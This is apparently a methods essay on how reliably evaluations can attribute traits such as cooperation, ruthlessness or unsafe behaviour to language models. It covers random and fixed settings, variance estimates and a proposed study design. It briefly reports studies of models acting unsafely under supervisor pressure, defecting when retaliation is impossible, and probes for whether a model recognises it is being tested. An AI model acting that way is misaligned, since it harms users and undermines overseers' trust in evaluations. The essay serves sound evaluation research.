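Dividing by the number of settings is right only if those settings are a sample from many that would have served equally well. Statisticians call such settings *random*. A *fixed* setting is one the tester chose for its own sake, and its results belong in a separate column. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether a colleague could have used a different setting and still run the same test.

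Paraphrases usually pass that test, so they are random. A kind persona and a ruthless one are fixed, because their average describes neither. The wording used to express the ruthless persona, however, is random. Opponents are fixed if an agent will always negotiate with the same system, and random if it will meet unfamiliar ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt variants as random but temperature as fixed, because the tester deliberately chooses its value.

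Testers often run one prompt and then describe the model in general, without noticing that they are treating a random setting as fixed. The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973, when researchers were drawing conclusions about language from the particular words in their experiments.

The right choice depends on the claim. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes this point about scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. A model's unusually good results with one scaffold are useful to someone choosing a complete system to deploy, but they count as error for someone ranking models in general.

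### What researchers have measured in games

The closest estimate for games comes from the interrogation version of the prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues analysed 250 average cooperation rates, one for each combination of five models, five languages and ten penalty sizes. Differences between models accounted for 45.4% of the variation, the model-by-language interaction for 17.0% and the model-by-penalty interaction for 17.9%. If we treat languages and penalty sizes as random, their published table gives these variances:

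| Part | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 0.021 |
| Model-by-language interaction | 0.011 |
| Model-by-penalty interaction | 0.009 |
| Remainder (three-way interaction and chance) | 0.006 |

A study with one language, one penalty size and 40 games per model would therefore have a coefficient of 0.44. With all five languages and all ten penalty sizes, the coefficient would be 0.87.

Suppose a tester uses all ten penalty sizes but only one language. With the same variances, the coefficient is 0.95 if the claim concerns that language alone (language is fixed) and 0.63 if it concerns languages in general (language is random). The order of the models depends on the language here. Averaged over the penalty sizes, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated most in English, Grok 4.20 in French and Vietnamese, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in Chinese and Arabic.

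These estimates are rough. With only five models, the true variance between models could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. Leaving out Grok removes nearly four-fifths of the model-by-penalty interaction and raises the one-setting coefficient from 0.44 to about 0.57. The interactions may also be larger than a typical tester would see, because the prompts in different languages weren't exact translations and the researchers chose penalty sizes that covered a huge range.

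*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) suggests that models differ consistently in the centipede game, in which two players take turns to either take money and end the game or let it continue. The study read each model's probability of taking the money directly, which removes sampling noise. Behaviour depended more on the model than on the version of the game or the type of prompt. But the study used only two versions of the game, and it compared the sources of variation without estimating their variances.

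No published study appears to have estimated how much the differences between models change when a harmful game is paraphrased, or when the situation in a wargame or negotiation changes. The interaction variance for harmful play is therefore unknown, and the figure of 0.020 is only an illustration. Outside games, the Aithos Foundation's insider-trading test would be suitable for making such an estimate.

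### Estimates from other tests

Estimates for other kinds of score differ too much to fill the gap. The most discouraging comes from *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026). Some researchers try to tell from a model's internal activity whether it has recognised a test. They score the model by the difference between its activity on prompts that announce a test and its activity on ordinary prompts. Noël built this score with 36 pairs of wordings on four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

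Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance, and the coefficient for a single pair of wordings was 0.018. Unlimited test questions would have raised it only to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.54. Noël calculates that about nine wordings would bring the coefficient to 0.80 if models differ as much as earlier publications imply, but a stricter analysis requires 56 ways of announcing the test. All four models come from one family, so they may be unusually hard to tell apart. The one-wording coefficient reached 0.263 in another family.

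The variances can also change with the measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but 4% in fluency. The model accounted for 41% in originality and 51% in fluency. A tester therefore can't assume that an interaction variance estimated for betrayal rates will also hold for escalation scores.

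If a language model judges the harm, the choice of judge is another setting. Messing had three judge models assess 141 answers from a safety benchmark, using different wordings of the judges' instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording on its own for less than 0.5%. The answers stayed the same throughout, so the second figure doesn't measure how the tested models react to a reworded prompt.

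The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the measured rate of harmful answers for some models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions with a single judge, and DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rates for two of the six models tested varied by 13 points or less. Because the effect differs between models, rewording the instructions could change the order of models with similar rates.

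### Must a trait survive every harmless rewording?

Researchers disagree about what an interaction means. Some, including Han and colleagues, hold that a trait has to stay the same under any rewording that leaves the game unchanged. They conclude that cooperation rates shouldn't count as fixed model traits.

The best argument for requiring many wordings is that people who hear that a model is ruthless will use it with their own prompts. If putting the prompt in a bulleted list can reverse the order of the models, the description won't help them predict how the model will behave. A ranking that sensitive also lets a careless or dishonest tester pick the wording that produces the order they prefer.

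Personality questionnaires have the same weakness. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 small models a general personality test and a questionnaire on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. For a substantial share of the questions, prompt changes that kept the meaning affected the answers more than switching between five personas did.

To meet this standard, a tester would have to collect wordings that independent reviewers accept as harmless before anyone sees the results, and then show that the models rank in the same order under nearly all of them. The difficulty is agreeing on which wordings are harmless. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept the dilemma when they renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", but the new names removed relevant information for any model that responds to the moral meaning of the original words.

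A strict version of the standard would also rule out most human traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that stable differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express personality from moment to moment. Psychologists still speak of traits because a person's average over many moments is far more stable than their behaviour in any single moment. If the share is 30%, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.90 for an average over 20 moments.

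### The case for conditional traits

Other researchers accept that a trait can be conditional. In 1995, the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a person's behaviour varies systematically with the situation. Two people might be equally aggressive on average, even though one consistently becomes aggressive when criticised and the other when ignored. *Machine individuality* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that rate words. If a model consistently rates a word higher or lower than the model's and the word's averages would predict, the paper treats that difference as part of the model's individuality. It counts only the variation between repeated ratings as noise.

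The best evidence from games is in Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Affonso had 25 models play 38 games, with random letters as the names of the moves. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than half of the rounds up to the ninth. In the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate, neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro ever cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time. Knowing whether the opponent can retaliate therefore predicts Gemini's moves better than any overall cooperation rate.

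The overall cooperation rates in the same study ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but they are not strong evidence for unconditional traits, because Claude's choices depended heavily on its opponent's. Claude cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, while GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. Against an opponent that always defects, the two models would therefore look almost the same after the first round. The overall rates also partly reflect different opponents, because the frontier models (the strongest in the study) played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the cheaper models played one another as well.

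After the fact, a researcher can present any interaction as a conditional trait, even "ruthless when its persona is a bulleted list". To support such a claim, the researcher has to name the condition in advance, test it with new wordings and stories, and find the same change each time. The claim that a model "escalates under deadlines" hasn't been tested this way, because Payne's games with deadlines also had different stories. Gemini's last-round defection still needs this test too, because Affonso planned checks with cover stories, goals and personas but didn't run them at scale.

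Models can have stable differences even when conditions have a large effect on their behaviour. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models simulated office jobs, which are not games, under 16 combinations of pressure from a supervisor, advice from colleagues and stored memories. It concludes that safety depends on the organisation around an agent and is not a fixed characteristic of the model. Going from neutral conditions to a harmful supervisor with protective colleagues raised the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 26.7% to 51.7%. But 12 of the 15 pairs of models kept their order (tau = 0.6), and Tencent's HY-3 was safest in both conditions. All three reversals involved Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from the highest rate to the fourth highest. Most of the change was therefore an effect of the setting, and the interaction between model and setting came mainly from Gemini.

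The two views mostly require the same experiment. The tester treats the deadline as fixed, uses the same randomly chosen wordings with and without it, and measures each model's average and how much the deadline changes it. A model can have a stable average, a stable reaction to deadlines, both or neither. If changing the wording reverses the result even within one condition, the experiment supports neither kind of trait.

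### A minimum design for a claim about a model

No fixed number of wordings is enough for every game, because the interaction variance has to come from a pilot. With the invented variances of 0.020 for both wordings and situations, 20 situations with a separate wording for each and 20 games apiece would reach a coefficient of 0.80. That makes 400 games per model, which is a reasonable starting point for a general claim. The rest of the design would be:

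- *The claim.* Before the first game, the tester names the exact model releases and lists the settings that the claim covers, marking each as random or fixed. The release matters because Affonso found a fall in cooperation from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano.
- *The wordings.* Several people write them independently, and someone who hasn't seen any results checks that the rules and payoffs are unchanged. None of them should come from the prompts used to develop the test.
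- *The pilot.* At least ten models play at least ten wordings, with two or more games each. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to emotionally attached users, warns that a variance estimated from only four personas is very uncertain, and the same applies to a handful of models.
- *The main test.* Every model plays the same combinations of situation and wording, against the same varied opponents. The tester reports results without a persona and with each persona in separate columns. If language models score the harm, at least three of them should do it.
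- *The results.* The tester publishes the score for every combination, the estimated variances and, for each pair of models, the share of combinations in which the order held.

A study of this size is cheap for simple games. Han and colleagues paid between $3.68 and $67 per model for 2,000 ten-round games, so 400 games would cost less than $14 even for the most expensive model. At the prices Duffy and colleagues paid, 400 full games of Diplomacy would cost between $300 and $5,000 per model, so replaying saved positions from many different games would be more practical.

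If the coefficient stays below 0.80, the tester can add situations and wordings or make a narrower claim. For example, there can be good evidence that model A betrays more than model B in a particular negotiation, across 20 wordings, even when there isn't good evidence that model A is more ruthless.
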